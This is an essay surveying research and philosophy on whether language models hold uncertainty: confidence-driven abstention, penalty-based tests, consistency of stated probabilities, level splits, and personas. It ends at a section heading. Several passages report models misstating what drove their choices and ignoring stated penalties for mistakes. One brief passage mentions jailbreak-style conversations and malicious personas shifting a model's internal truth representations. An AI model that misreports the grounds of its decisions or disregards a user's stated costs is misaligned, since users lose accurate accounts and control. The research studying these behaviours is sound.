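Some of the researchers who traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence have also studied when models decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They first made each model choose an answer, without the option to decline. They measured its confidence as the probability of the chosen answer's token, corrected by temperature scaling fitted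 on a separate set of questions. Because the model could not yet decline, this measure could not simply reflect a decision to do so.

They then asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. With the new option, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right.

GPT-4o tended to decline the questions on which it had been less confident. The researchers described this tendency with a logistic curve,

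P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bC))),

where C is the earlier confidence. The model is equally likely to answer or decline when a + bC = 0, which is at C = −a/b. They put this point at about 77%, using a version of the formula that also included the difficulty of the question. With confidence as the only predictor, their coefficients are a = 2.746 and b = −4.871, which give 56%, so the 77% is best treated as a rough estimate. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence made the model about 12 points less likely to decline.

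The model might have been responding to features of the questions instead of its own confidence. The researchers therefore compared the effect of confidence with the effects of each question's topic and wording, how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs, and how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these. It still left most of the behaviour unexplained, reducing the log loss by only about 11% compared with predicting the same rate of declining for every question.

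The instructions also make this experiment harder to interpret. They told the model that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model that chose the fifth option may have been unsure which answer was right, or fairly sure that none was.

A later part of the study avoids this ambiguity. The researchers told the models to rate their confidence silently, answer if it was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose the fifth option. The threshold varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and the confidence recorded in the first part of the study affected its choices about as strongly as the threshold did. But it followed the instruction loosely and was much too cautious. According to the fitted formula, when its confidence was 80%, it declined half the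 time at a threshold of 46%, though it should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

### Changing confidence inside the model

These results show that confidence and declining go together. To test whether one causes the other, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was slight. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations while it worked on 500 other questions.

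The model declined about 28% of these questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The extra answers were somewhat less reliable. When the model answered, it was right 59.2% of the time under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence one.

The researchers also estimated that about 67% of the push's effect came from shifting probability between the four answers and the option to decline, and 26% from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence. They conclude that confidence drives the decision.

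The 67% is less informative than it sounds. The model always chose its most probable option, so it declined exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. Shifting probability from the answers to the fifth option is therefore almost the same as deciding to decline. The direction has a similar problem, since the researchers found it by comparing the model's preference for answering with its preference for declining. It may represent a readiness to pick the fifth option rather than doubt about the answer.

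A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), largely avoids this problem. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence without telling them that they could decline. The models then decided whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found a direction in the activations that was specific to stated confidence, and pushing the model along this direction changed how often it withheld its answers. The direction was therefore connected to both the model's stated confidence and its decisions to withhold answers, which is better evidence for a state with the role of uncertainty than either connection would be alone.

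The follow-up also raises a doubt about the causes of that state. In four models that don't write out their reasoning, stated confidence did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. On the measure Ferdous used, where a useless signal scores 0.5, ratings in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65. They typically scored 0.13 higher at predicting which answers the model would withhold. Token probabilities predicted correctness and withholding about equally well. Stated confidence was also the better guide to withholding in four models that do write out their reasoning.

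This difference alone would not be a fault. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, but even well-calibrated ratings can't perfectly predict which answers are right. Kumaran allowed for this by removing the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer.

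For a functionalist, a state that leads a model to withhold some answers and give others has some of the right effects to count as uncertainty, but perhaps not the right causes. A credence can be inaccurate, but it has to respond to evidence. If the model chooses which answers to withhold for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, its state is closer to caution or boldness than to doubt. Stated confidence seems to be a mixture of doubt and these other states, since it partly overlapped with the token probabilities, which were better at identifying correct answers.

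### Penalties for wrong answers

How sure someone should be before answering depends on the cost of a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models take this into account, using a method they call RiskEval. They told each model that it would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, answering has an expected score of

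c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ.

This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

A model with a confidence of 0.8 should therefore answer as long as the penalty is at most 4, since 4/5 = 0.8. With a penalty of 10 it needs a confidence of about 0.91, and with a penalty of 100 about 0.99.

The researchers tested ten models with penalties of up to 100. The models kept answering almost every hard question as the penalty grew, when they should have abstained more often. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

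The table gives results for six of the models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable, so with a penalty of 10, a wrong answer counts as −0.91, a correct one as 0.09 and abstaining as 0. The last column shows the score each model would have had if a simple program had applied the rule to its stated confidence.

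| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Actual score | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

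GPT-5 nano is the clearest case. Its average stated confidence was about 50%, so under the rule it should have abstained from most of the questions, but only 19% of its decisions fitted the rule. A high percentage in that column isn't always a good sign, because a model that always stated 100% confidence and always answered would fit the rule perfectly.

Every score in the last column is still negative, some only slightly, so even with the rule the models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The rule is only as good as the confidence it uses, and the models were badly overconfident on these questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.73.

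The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Wang and colleagues list this among the models' failures at one point but call it desirable elsewhere. The second view seems right, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. It is a reason to be more careful about answering, though, so the models should have changed their decisions about whether to answer.

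They conclude that the models have information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. One could object that the models may not care about the points. The tiger agent's payoffs were part of the program that chose its actions, whereas these penalties were only a sentence in a prompt. If training has made a model value giving an answer, it might be unsure and answer anyway, just as Nora's price for a ticket depended on what a dollar was worth to her. The models could then be uncertain and still behave this way, but their behaviour would no longer be evidence that they are uncertain. And a user who had stated the penalty for mistakes would still have a model that ignores it.

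### Does the stated probability explain the choice?

Researchers can test the connection between confidence and choice without knowing what a model values. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave each model the same information and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

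The paper's main test uses the patient's true condition, which the model is never given. If the stated probability is the belief behind the model's choice, it should contain everything the model has concluded about whether the patient is ill. Once we know that probability, also knowing the true condition should not help us predict the choice.

For example, suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 60% probability of having a condition, and 120 of them have it. If its diagnoses depend only on that 60%, perhaps with some randomness, it might diagnose the condition in 70% of the patients, but the rate should be about the same among the ill and the healthy. If it instead diagnoses the condition in 85% of the ill patients and 50% of the healthy ones, it must have used information in the patients' descriptions that its stated probability left out.

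Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. They took cases of heart disease and diabetes from real patient data, and cases of fever and crying in children from Bayesian networks built by a specialist. In the first version of the paper, all 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, knowing the truth improved predictions of the model's choices by 4% for heart disease and 12% for crying, but not clearly for diabetes. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek-R1 on fever.

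These percentages may exaggerate the problem. The model's choice can depend only on the patient's description and on chance, so knowing the truth can't help a predictor that makes full use of the description. Yet when the researchers also gave their predictor the description, knowing the truth still helped in 12 of the 16 combinations. They took this as further evidence of inconsistency, but the remaining improvement must come from the statistical method, perhaps because the predictor used the descriptions imperfectly or because each case appeared five times. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on heart disease, that improvement was 13%, compared with 16% in the original test, so much of the 16% may have nothing to do with the model's beliefs.

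A second test is whether choices move in the right direction. As the stated probability rises, a model should become more inclined to diagnose the condition than to rule it out. The researchers grouped cases by stated probability, compared the groups and counted how often the choices clearly moved the wrong way. When they compared diagnosing with ruling out, the violation rate was 0% in 15 of the 16 combinations and 50% in the other, Llama 4 Scout on diabetes. Violations were more common in comparisons that involved deferring, occurring in half of the combinations at rates of up to 33%. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none on any task.

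Several models were less consistent about deferring, which matters because deferring is the choice in which doubt should be most visible. Even so, their stated probabilities were clearly and systematically related to their choices, which would not be the case if the models had made up the numbers on request. The models couldn't simply have adjusted one to match the other, because they gave the number and made the choice in separate conversations.

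Wilder, one of the paper's authors, argues in a blog post that strong models come close enough to passing that it is useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks like these. Wilder compares this interpretivist conclusion to Dennett's view. Yamin and colleagues add that passing the tests would not prove that a model had beliefs. An agent that chose at random and reported random probabilities would pass the test that uses the true condition, because neither its choices nor its reports would have anything to do with the patient.

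### Stated and actual grounds

Even if a model's confidence affects its choices, the model may be wrong about what influenced them. Freedman and Toni (2026) studied this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, though they looked at priorities rather than confidence. They asked four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two options that differed in four attributes. For example, two drugs could each be low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

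The researchers used 400 such problems on each theme to estimate how much weight each attribute had in a model's choices. They scored the three levels as −1, 0 and 1 and multiplied the difference between the options on each attribute by that attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A is one level better in efficacy, drug B is two levels better in safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy then counts 1.5 in favour of A and safety counts 2 in favour of B, so the formula predicts that the model will choose B because of safety.

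On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified in only 61.0% of cases. Part of this gap came from near-ties, where two attributes mattered almost equally. The named attribute differed from the formula's in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top attributes were closest in importance, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where one attribute was most clearly ahead.

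Freedman and Toni tested whether the formula or the model was right about the reason for a choice by removing one attribute from the descriptions in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute that the formula identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one that the model had named changed it in 36%. The formula was therefore the better guide to what the choice depended on, though the attribute the model named often mattered too. The models also weren't naming attributes at random, since they hardly ever named the symmetry of the packaging when the researchers substituted it for durability.

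If models' reports of their confidence are like their reports of their reasons, we should expect them to be related to what drives behaviour but not to describe it fully. The medical tests and the study of withheld answers both fit this. So a model whose behaviour doesn't match its stated confidence may still have a degree of confidence that does match its behaviour.

### Why the results differ

Kumaran and colleagues found that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer, while Wang and colleagues found that models answer regardless. Differences between models probably aren't the main reason the findings conflict. Kumaran's study included DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary version of Qwen3-Next, and Wang's study, RiskEval, included the closely related DeepSeek-V3.2 and the thinking version of Qwen3-Next.

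The prompts differed more. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged models to be safe, while the basic RiskEval prompt mentioned abstaining in its scoring rules but then told the model to give its best answer. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model declines. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model rewrite the instructions in 20 ways and used a version with which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions when it was free to choose.

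This selection was reasonable, since studying what declining depends on requires a model that sometimes declines. But the study therefore shows how confidence affects declining once a prompt has induced it, not how often models decline when their confidence is low without such a prompt. With its original instructions, Gemma might have behaved much like the models in RiskEval.

The speaker in Jessica's anecdote points out that people's beliefs also vary with how researchers ask for them. But a person who is unsure of an answer and faces a heavy penalty for a mistake usually holds back without needing 20 versions of the instructions.

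The format of the task may also have mattered. In the abstention study, abstaining was one of five numbered options and took a single token, just as answering did. In RiskEval, a model worked out an answer in its own words, stated its confidence and decided whether to abstain, all in one response. Having already produced an answer may have made it more likely to submit one. Kumaran's follow-up separated answering from deciding whether to submit the answer, and models did withhold answers, including on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*.

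The models in RiskEval also had to turn a penalty into a threshold, whereas Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold outright. The calculation is easy compared with the questions the models were answering, so they could probably do it, but they may not have tried.

Finally, the studies measured confidence differently. RiskEval used the confidence that the models stated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' decisions might fit an internal probability better. This could explain why a model answered despite a stated confidence of 70%, but it doesn't easily explain why the penalty made so little difference. As the threshold rises from 50% to 99%, a model should start to abstain on questions where its real confidence lies between those values. A model that still answered almost everything would need a real confidence above 99% on nearly all of the questions, most of which it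 got wrong.

The best explanation is probably that these models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer but have a strong tendency to answer, which some prompts and formats overcome. All ten models in RiskEval date from 2025, so stronger recent models may do better. Researchers are also trying to reduce this tendency. For example, *I-CALM* (2026) is about giving models incentives to abstain according to their confidence.

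### Hedging, checking and revising

None of these experiments tests whether a model hedges without being asked. Stating 60% confidence on request is a kind of hedge, but an uncertain speaker also says "I think" or "most likely" unprompted. To show that a model's hedges come from doubt, researchers would have to change its internal confidence and see whether such phrases became more or less common in ordinary answers.

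The abstention study comes close to testing whether models seek information. When Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, they described the fifth option as asking a better-informed model for advice. But the models never received any advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used it. Whether a model asks is also hard to interpret without some measure of what it believes. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a medical system may fail to ask a patient further questions because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or to avoid burdening the patient.

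The probe experiments by Schouten and colleagues are some evidence that models revise their internal states, but irrelevant text often affected those states too. It would be more convincing if relevant evidence changed the same state that makes a model withhold its answers, and irrelevant text did not change it.

A demanding test would be whether a model's doubt about one answer carries over to other answers that depend on it. Suppose a model is 60% confident about who won an award, and a researcher asks where the winner was born. Even if the model knows where its favoured candidate was born, it should be no more than about 60% confident in its answer, unless the other candidates might have been born there too. If it gives the birthplace with 95% confidence, or plans a trip there for the winner's biographer, its doubt about the winner has not affected its answer or its plan.

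## When a part is uncertain and the whole is not

A system can contain something that looks like a credence and still treat the matter as settled. Rosa describes a symbolic program that calculates and stores probabilities correctly but has an extra rule for talking to users. If a claim's probability is above 0.95, the program prints the claim as a plain sentence without the probability. It has stored 0.96 for the claim that Quentin will make a new movie, so it prints "Quentin will make a new movie".

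In another of Rosa's examples, a neural network is part of a larger system that treats any claim scoring above 0.80 as true. The network outputs 0.85 for a claim, and the system then bases conclusions and plans on that claim, just as it would if it were certain of it.

Rosa calls such cases level splits and compares two ways of describing them. On the no-uncertainty view, neither number is a state of uncertainty, because neither has the effects that uncertainty must have. On the ignored-uncertainty view, the number makes the whole system uncertain, but the system ignores its uncertainty. Rosa prefers the no-uncertainty view. Rosa also mentions a part-only view, on which only the network is uncertain, not the system around it, but leaves this view out of the final comparison.

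### Does the system ignore its own doubts?

The ignored-uncertainty view explains a natural complaint. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.85 that a shadow on an X-ray is harmless, and the hospital's system sends the patient home without another scan. We want to say that the system should have taken its own uncertainty into account. If the system had no uncertainty, that complaint is mistaken, and Rosa counts this against the no-uncertainty view.

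We lose little, because we can still make two other complaints that don't require the system to have had doubts. The system acted as if there were no chance that the shadow was dangerous, when the evidence left a 15% chance. We can also blame the engineers for a rule that throws away useful information.

Rosa's main objection to the ignored-uncertainty view concerns systems with more than one part. Suppose one network reads an X-ray and gives a 60% probability of pneumonia, while a separate program reads a laboratory result and is certain of pneumonia. Whenever they disagree, the system follows the laboratory program. It would be odd to say that this system is uncertain about pneumonia and ignoring its doubts. Defenders of the view therefore need a rule for when uncertainty in one part makes the whole system uncertain.

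They could say that the whole inherits a part's uncertainty unless a better-informed part has settled the question. But suppose the laboratory program is certain only because a bug makes it report every sample as positive. The program is then not better informed, so under this rule the system is uncertain about pneumonia, even though the system reasons and acts exactly as before. The rule seems to identify what the system ought to doubt rather than what it actually doubts.

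Rosa's other objection concerns a network that predicts rain. The total input to its output unit registers the probability of rain, and the unit gives 1 if that input is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the input is 0.7, the network outputs 1, and most people would call it overconfident rather than secretly unsure. A defender of the ignored-uncertainty view can agree, but must then explain why the 0.7 doesn't make this network uncertain when the 0.85 makes the larger system uncertain.

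This objection is stronger because an engineer could move the rule about 0.80 from the larger system into the network's output unit without changing how the system responds to any input. It is hard to believe that moving a line of code could turn a system that ignores its doubts into one that has none. The change is also a problem for the part-only view, since the network would go from uncertain to certain while the whole system behaved as before.

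The no-uncertainty view depends only on what the number does in the system as a whole, so it needs no rule about inheritance. Rosa finds it simpler for that reason. But it is doubtful that the view gives the right answer about Quentin.

### What happens to the number afterwards

Rosa expects an uncertain speaker to hedge. That is reasonable if the speaker is 60% sure, but people constantly make flat statements about things they are 96% sure of, as Nora does about her train. We should expect the same of a speaker who is 96% sure when little depends on the answer.

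The program's uncertainty also shows in its answers to other questions. If a user asks whether it is true that Quentin will not make a new movie, the program states the probability, 0.04, because it is below the threshold. If the program has also stored 0.9 for an unrelated claim, and the user asks whether that claim is true and Quentin will make a new movie, it calculates 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 and states that probability too. A program that was certain Quentin would make the movie would have answered 0 and 0.9.

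So the 0.96 does much of what Rosa requires uncertainty to do, and the program is slightly uncertain about the movie. It leaves the number out of only one kind of sentence, so it isn't really ignoring its uncertainty.

The system that rounds 0.85 up to "true" is different because it reasons with the rounded result. If it has discarded the original probabilities, it will be as sure of a plan that depends on ten such claims as of a plan that depends on one, and the no-uncertainty view describes it correctly.

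The system might, however, have kept the probabilities. Suppose it gave the claim a probability of 0.85, and a new test result is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds on the claim fall from about 5.7 to 2.8, and its probability falls to 0.74. The system could then stop treating the claim as true. A system that had replaced the 0.85 with 1 could not, because no finite likelihood ratio lowers a probability of 1. A system that keeps the original probability can therefore rely on the claim while still being uncertain about it, much as a doctor writes down a diagnosis but remains ready to change it.

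### Changing the stakes

An uncertain agent can be right to rely on a claim with a probability of 0.85. The formula that Wang and colleagues used to turn penalties into thresholds gives a threshold of 0.80 if a success gains 1 point and a mistake loses 4, and 0.95 if a mistake loses 19.

With a loss of 4 points, Rosa's system and an agent that weighs its doubts would make the same choice. With a loss of 19, the agent would hold back at 0.85, while a system with a fixed threshold of 0.80 would go ahead. We can therefore find out which kind of system we have by changing the stakes. If the threshold rises with the loss, the 0.85 affects decisions as a credence should, and there was no level split.

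The test is less useful for choosing between the views once we know that the threshold is fixed, because both then predict the same behaviour. A defender of the ignored-uncertainty view could reply that the number still matters, because the system would have held back at 0.75. This shows that the network's output works as a crude measure of confidence. But the whole system responds to 0.85 exactly as it does to 1, so its own attitude to the claim seems to be the same in both cases.

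*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open language models with a prompt that offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

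The models might have had trouble judging their own confidence, so Moon also ran a test that gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct. They only had to decide whether to submit it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored about 0.04. In this test at least, they behaved like a system with a fixed rule. Larger models may behave differently. Moon reports that four leading models in a study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as t rose, although they would have scored higher by never answering when t was 0.75 or 0.9.

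### Reluctant hikers and unanimous committees

People sometimes act against their doubts. Suppose a hiker thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the ice on a lake will break, but walks across because friends are watching. The hiker is clearly uncertain, and the doubt still has many other effects. The hiker stays close to the shore, listens for cracks and would gladly turn back if someone else suggested it. If the hiker strode across the middle and planned to drive a truck over the same ice that afternoon, we would wonder whether the doubt was real. A defender of the ignored-uncertainty view could cite this example, but it supports attributing uncertainty only to a system that overrides its doubts in one decision, not to one in which they never have any effect.

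A committee's vote can also hide its members' doubts. Suppose five engineers vote on whether a bridge is safe. Each is 70% confident that it is, so all five vote yes. If the committee then opens the bridge with a weight limit and orders another inspection in a month, it is acting as an uncertain body would, despite the unanimous vote. If it opens the bridge to all traffic and cancels the inspections, the committee is certain even though every member has doubts.

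The part-only view is clearly right about the committee that cancels the inspections. Each engineer can hesitate, ask questions and change their mind without the committee, so their doubts don't depend on what the committee does with them. A network's output unit can't do any of this, but some parts of machines are more like the engineers. If the tiger agent listened for the tiger several times and then reported 0.85 to a larger system that rounded it up, the agent would still have been uncertain.

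A committee can also have good reason to be more confident than its members, without ignoring any of their doubts. If the engineers relied on independent evidence, each was right 70% of the time, and the bridge was initially as likely to be safe as not, five votes for "safe" would raise the odds of safety to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. The committee should then be about 99% confident. If the engineers had all read the same report, the committee should be only 70% confident.

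### Uncertainty in perception

The visual system may also be uncertain about something while the perceiver seems sure. *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (Block, 2018) describes brain cells that respond most strongly to downward motion but also respond, more weakly, to other directions, even sideways. Many scientists interpret such activity as a set of hypotheses with different probabilities. On that interpretation, the visual system is uncertain about the direction. Yet an object that moves straight down in good light, directly in front of us, doesn't look at all as if it were moving sideways.

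One explanation is that unconscious stages of vision represent all the probabilities, and conscious perception only samples from them. Block's objection is that the standard sampling models explain how people decide on an answer to a question, such as whether a bar tilts left or right. But the sides of a screen look vertical even to someone who isn't trying to answer such a question.

Block thinks it more likely that rival patterns of activity compete until one wins or they merge, and that only the result becomes conscious. This competition need not involve representing probabilities, just as a wrestling match can have a likely winner without the wrestlers representing the odds. Block also gives the example of pea plants with their roots divided between two pots. When nutrients were scarce, the plants grew more roots in the pot where the supply varied, and when nutrients were plentiful, they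 grew more in the pot where it was steady. They responded to variability without a nervous system or anything researchers could identify as a representation of uncertainty.

If Block is right, probabilities are useful for describing perception but the visual system doesn't represent them, so no part of it is uncertain in the relevant sense. The philosopher Steven Gross defends the evidence for probabilistic representation against this challenge. A functionalist might also find the example of the peas less convincing. Block allows that "monitoring competition" and "monitoring uncertainty" can describe the same process in the brain. If that process makes later stages of vision rely less on weak signals, it already performs part of the function of uncertainty.

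*Perceptual Confidence* (Morrison 2016) questions whether the perceiver is sure. As your friend Isaac approaches from a distance, he looks more and more likely to be Isaac. Morrison holds that this confidence belongs to the experience itself and not only to the beliefs it causes. Even if you know that Isaac is out of town, the figure might still look as if it could be him. Denison (2017) replies that someone looking into a mist can report a dark shape quite confidently and becomes less confident only when asked to identify it.

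Morrison holds that the perceiver's experience is also uncertain, at least about distant or blurry things. The two levels differ only if early stages of vision have degrees of confidence and the experience does not. Morrison notes that opponents of perceptual confidence can accept this combination.

Block also cites an experiment that suggests people's doubts can reflect some of the evidence in their brains and not the rest. Peters and colleagues recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients as they decided whether noisy pictures showed faces or houses. The patients' decisions depended on the activity for both options, but their confidence depended only on the activity for the option they had chosen. Evidence for a house could therefore affect whether a patient chose "face" without making the patient less confident in that choice.

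### How a 60/40 split becomes a flat answer

The things that might be uncertain in a deployed language model include the weights, a single conversation, the character the model plays, and the whole product, with its search tools and the decoding rule that picks tokens.

Suppose a user asks whether a certain battle took place in spring, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4. If the software always picks the most probable token, every user reads "Yes, it did". If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, about six users in ten read "Yes, it did" and the rest read "No, it took place in autumn". Either way, no user sees any sign of doubt, because the software passes on only the token it picked.

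*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a way to measure this mismatch. Researchers sample repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence, which would be about 0.6 for "Yes", and compare it with how decisive the wording is. "Yes, it did" is completely decisive. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 for how well the two match. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models without special instructions scored about 0.5 or less, no better than if their decisiveness were random. They often gave highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain by this measure. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores by up to 0.2.

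But this measure compares separate conversations, and there may be no doubt within any of them. Shanahan considers AI agents that role-play a whole distribution of characters at once rather than a single one. On this account, the 60/40 split could come from characters who are all 60% confident that the battle took place in spring, or from a mixture in which 60% are certain of spring and 40% are certain of autumn. The token probabilities would be the same, but the later conversation could be very different. If a user who has read "Yes, it did" asks whether to print that in a textbook, a hesitant character would advise checking first, while a certain one would say yes.

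A model can still be uncertain after it answers without hedging, because later tokens depend on more than the text. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that a transformer also stores internal information about each token and can use it when processing later ones. One example is the confidence rating that Gemma 3 27B stores after an answer. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, 64,000 separate links carry information from the first 100 tokens to the next one. A conversation in which the model answers without hedging but stores a doubt resembles the program that spoke flatly about Quentin, because the doubt can still affect what comes next.

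A model may contain two measures of confidence that disagree. In four models, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other. This is a little like Rosa's two-part system, except that neither measure simply overrules the other.

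Models that reason in writing can express doubt and then give a settled answer. In an example from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence in a legal text overruled an earlier decision. Its reasoning wavered, but its final answer was a firm and correct "No". Of the three methods tested, one based on repeated sampling gave that answer the highest confidence. If the reasoning resolved the doubt, nothing is wrong with the settled answer, since people also waver before they make up their minds. The example would be a level split only if the doubt remained after the reasoning.

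### The conversation or the character?

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model as an alternative because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California, while each server handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates the proposal with Amazon's shopping cart, which also runs on many machines but is still a real thing customers can use.

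Uncertainty gives us another reason to focus on the conversation. Suppose a user pastes in part of a medieval chronicle that dates the battle to May, and the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.95 in that conversation but stays at 0.6 for other users. The weights haven't changed, so they can't be what became more confident. They may still have a standing uncertainty about the battle, in Chalmers's sense of dispositional attitudes located in the weights, because they produce a 60/40 split whenever someone asks without supplying evidence.

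A conversation can also switch from one model to another, for instance when a product sends a difficult question to a stronger model. Chalmers holds that the same entity continues through the switch. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model receives the text but none of the old model's internal states, and has to form its own by processing the whole text again. If the old model wrote "Yes, it did" but retained some doubt, the new one receives only the flat answer, and any doubt it has is newly formed. For uncertainty, at least, it seems better to describe this as one system replacing another than as a single system that changed its mind for no reason.

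Others think the beliefs belong to the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues on interpretivist grounds that the character can have a mind, while the language model only runs the simulation. Beckmann and Butlin consider two related proposals about personas, which are stable characters such as the helpful assistant. One is that a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in a conversation. The other is that a mind consists of the mechanisms in the model that produce that persona wherever it appears.

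These proposals allow a new kind of split between levels. Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a medieval monk who is certain that the Sun goes round the Earth. The monk shows no doubt, but if the user ends the game, the assistant immediately gives the modern view. If the model internally represented the claim as false throughout, the monk's certainty was only an act.

Experiments suggest that some conversations change a model more deeply than others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers gave a Gemma model ready-made conversations involving role-play or attempts to bypass its safeguards. Its internal representations of whether claims were true changed greatly for questions connected with the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for general ones. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that playing a historical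 figure, such as Darwin, leaves these representations largely intact, while a lasting shift to a malicious persona changes them more broadly. So we have more reason to attribute the doubts of a deep persona to the system than those of a character it briefly plays.

### What the product adds

The product can be uncertain in ways that its language model is not. Suppose the company adds a rule that the software searches the web before answering if "Yes" and "No" both have a probability above 0.2. The weights and the 60/40 split haven't changed, but the split now makes the product look for the information it lacks. If the product also uses what it finds, it is uncertain about the battle even by Rosa's standard, whether or not the assistant's final answer contains a hedge.

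Moon tested a simpler addition, a program that let a model's answer through only if a corrected estimate of the probability that it was true exceeded the threshold t. By design, the combined system could never answer more questions as t rose. At t = 0.5, it clearly scored better than the models did when they were instructed to answer or abstain and decided for themselves. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the combined system scored worse at t = 0.75. Stakes affected its decisions, though they had hardly affected those of the models alone, but how well it chose when to abstain depended on the quality of the estimates.

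A company can also remove signs of doubt by instructing the assistant never to hedge and switching off the web search. A conversation might still contain the information that the answer is only 60% likely. If that information affected nothing the product did, the product would not be uncertain about the battle. But a researcher who examined the activations could still find doubt in the conversation if the information affected the model's later reasoning.

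## Are consciousness, self-monitoring or coherence also required?

Suppose a chatbot assigns a probability of 60% to the claim that a battle took place in spring, and this leads it to search the web, hedge its answer and change its mind when it finds a chronicle. Assigning this probability affects the chatbot's behavior as uncertainty typically would. Some philosophers would still deny that the chatbot is uncertain, on the grounds that it isn't conscious, doesn't monitor its own states, or gives probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

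### Consciousness and the feeling of doubt

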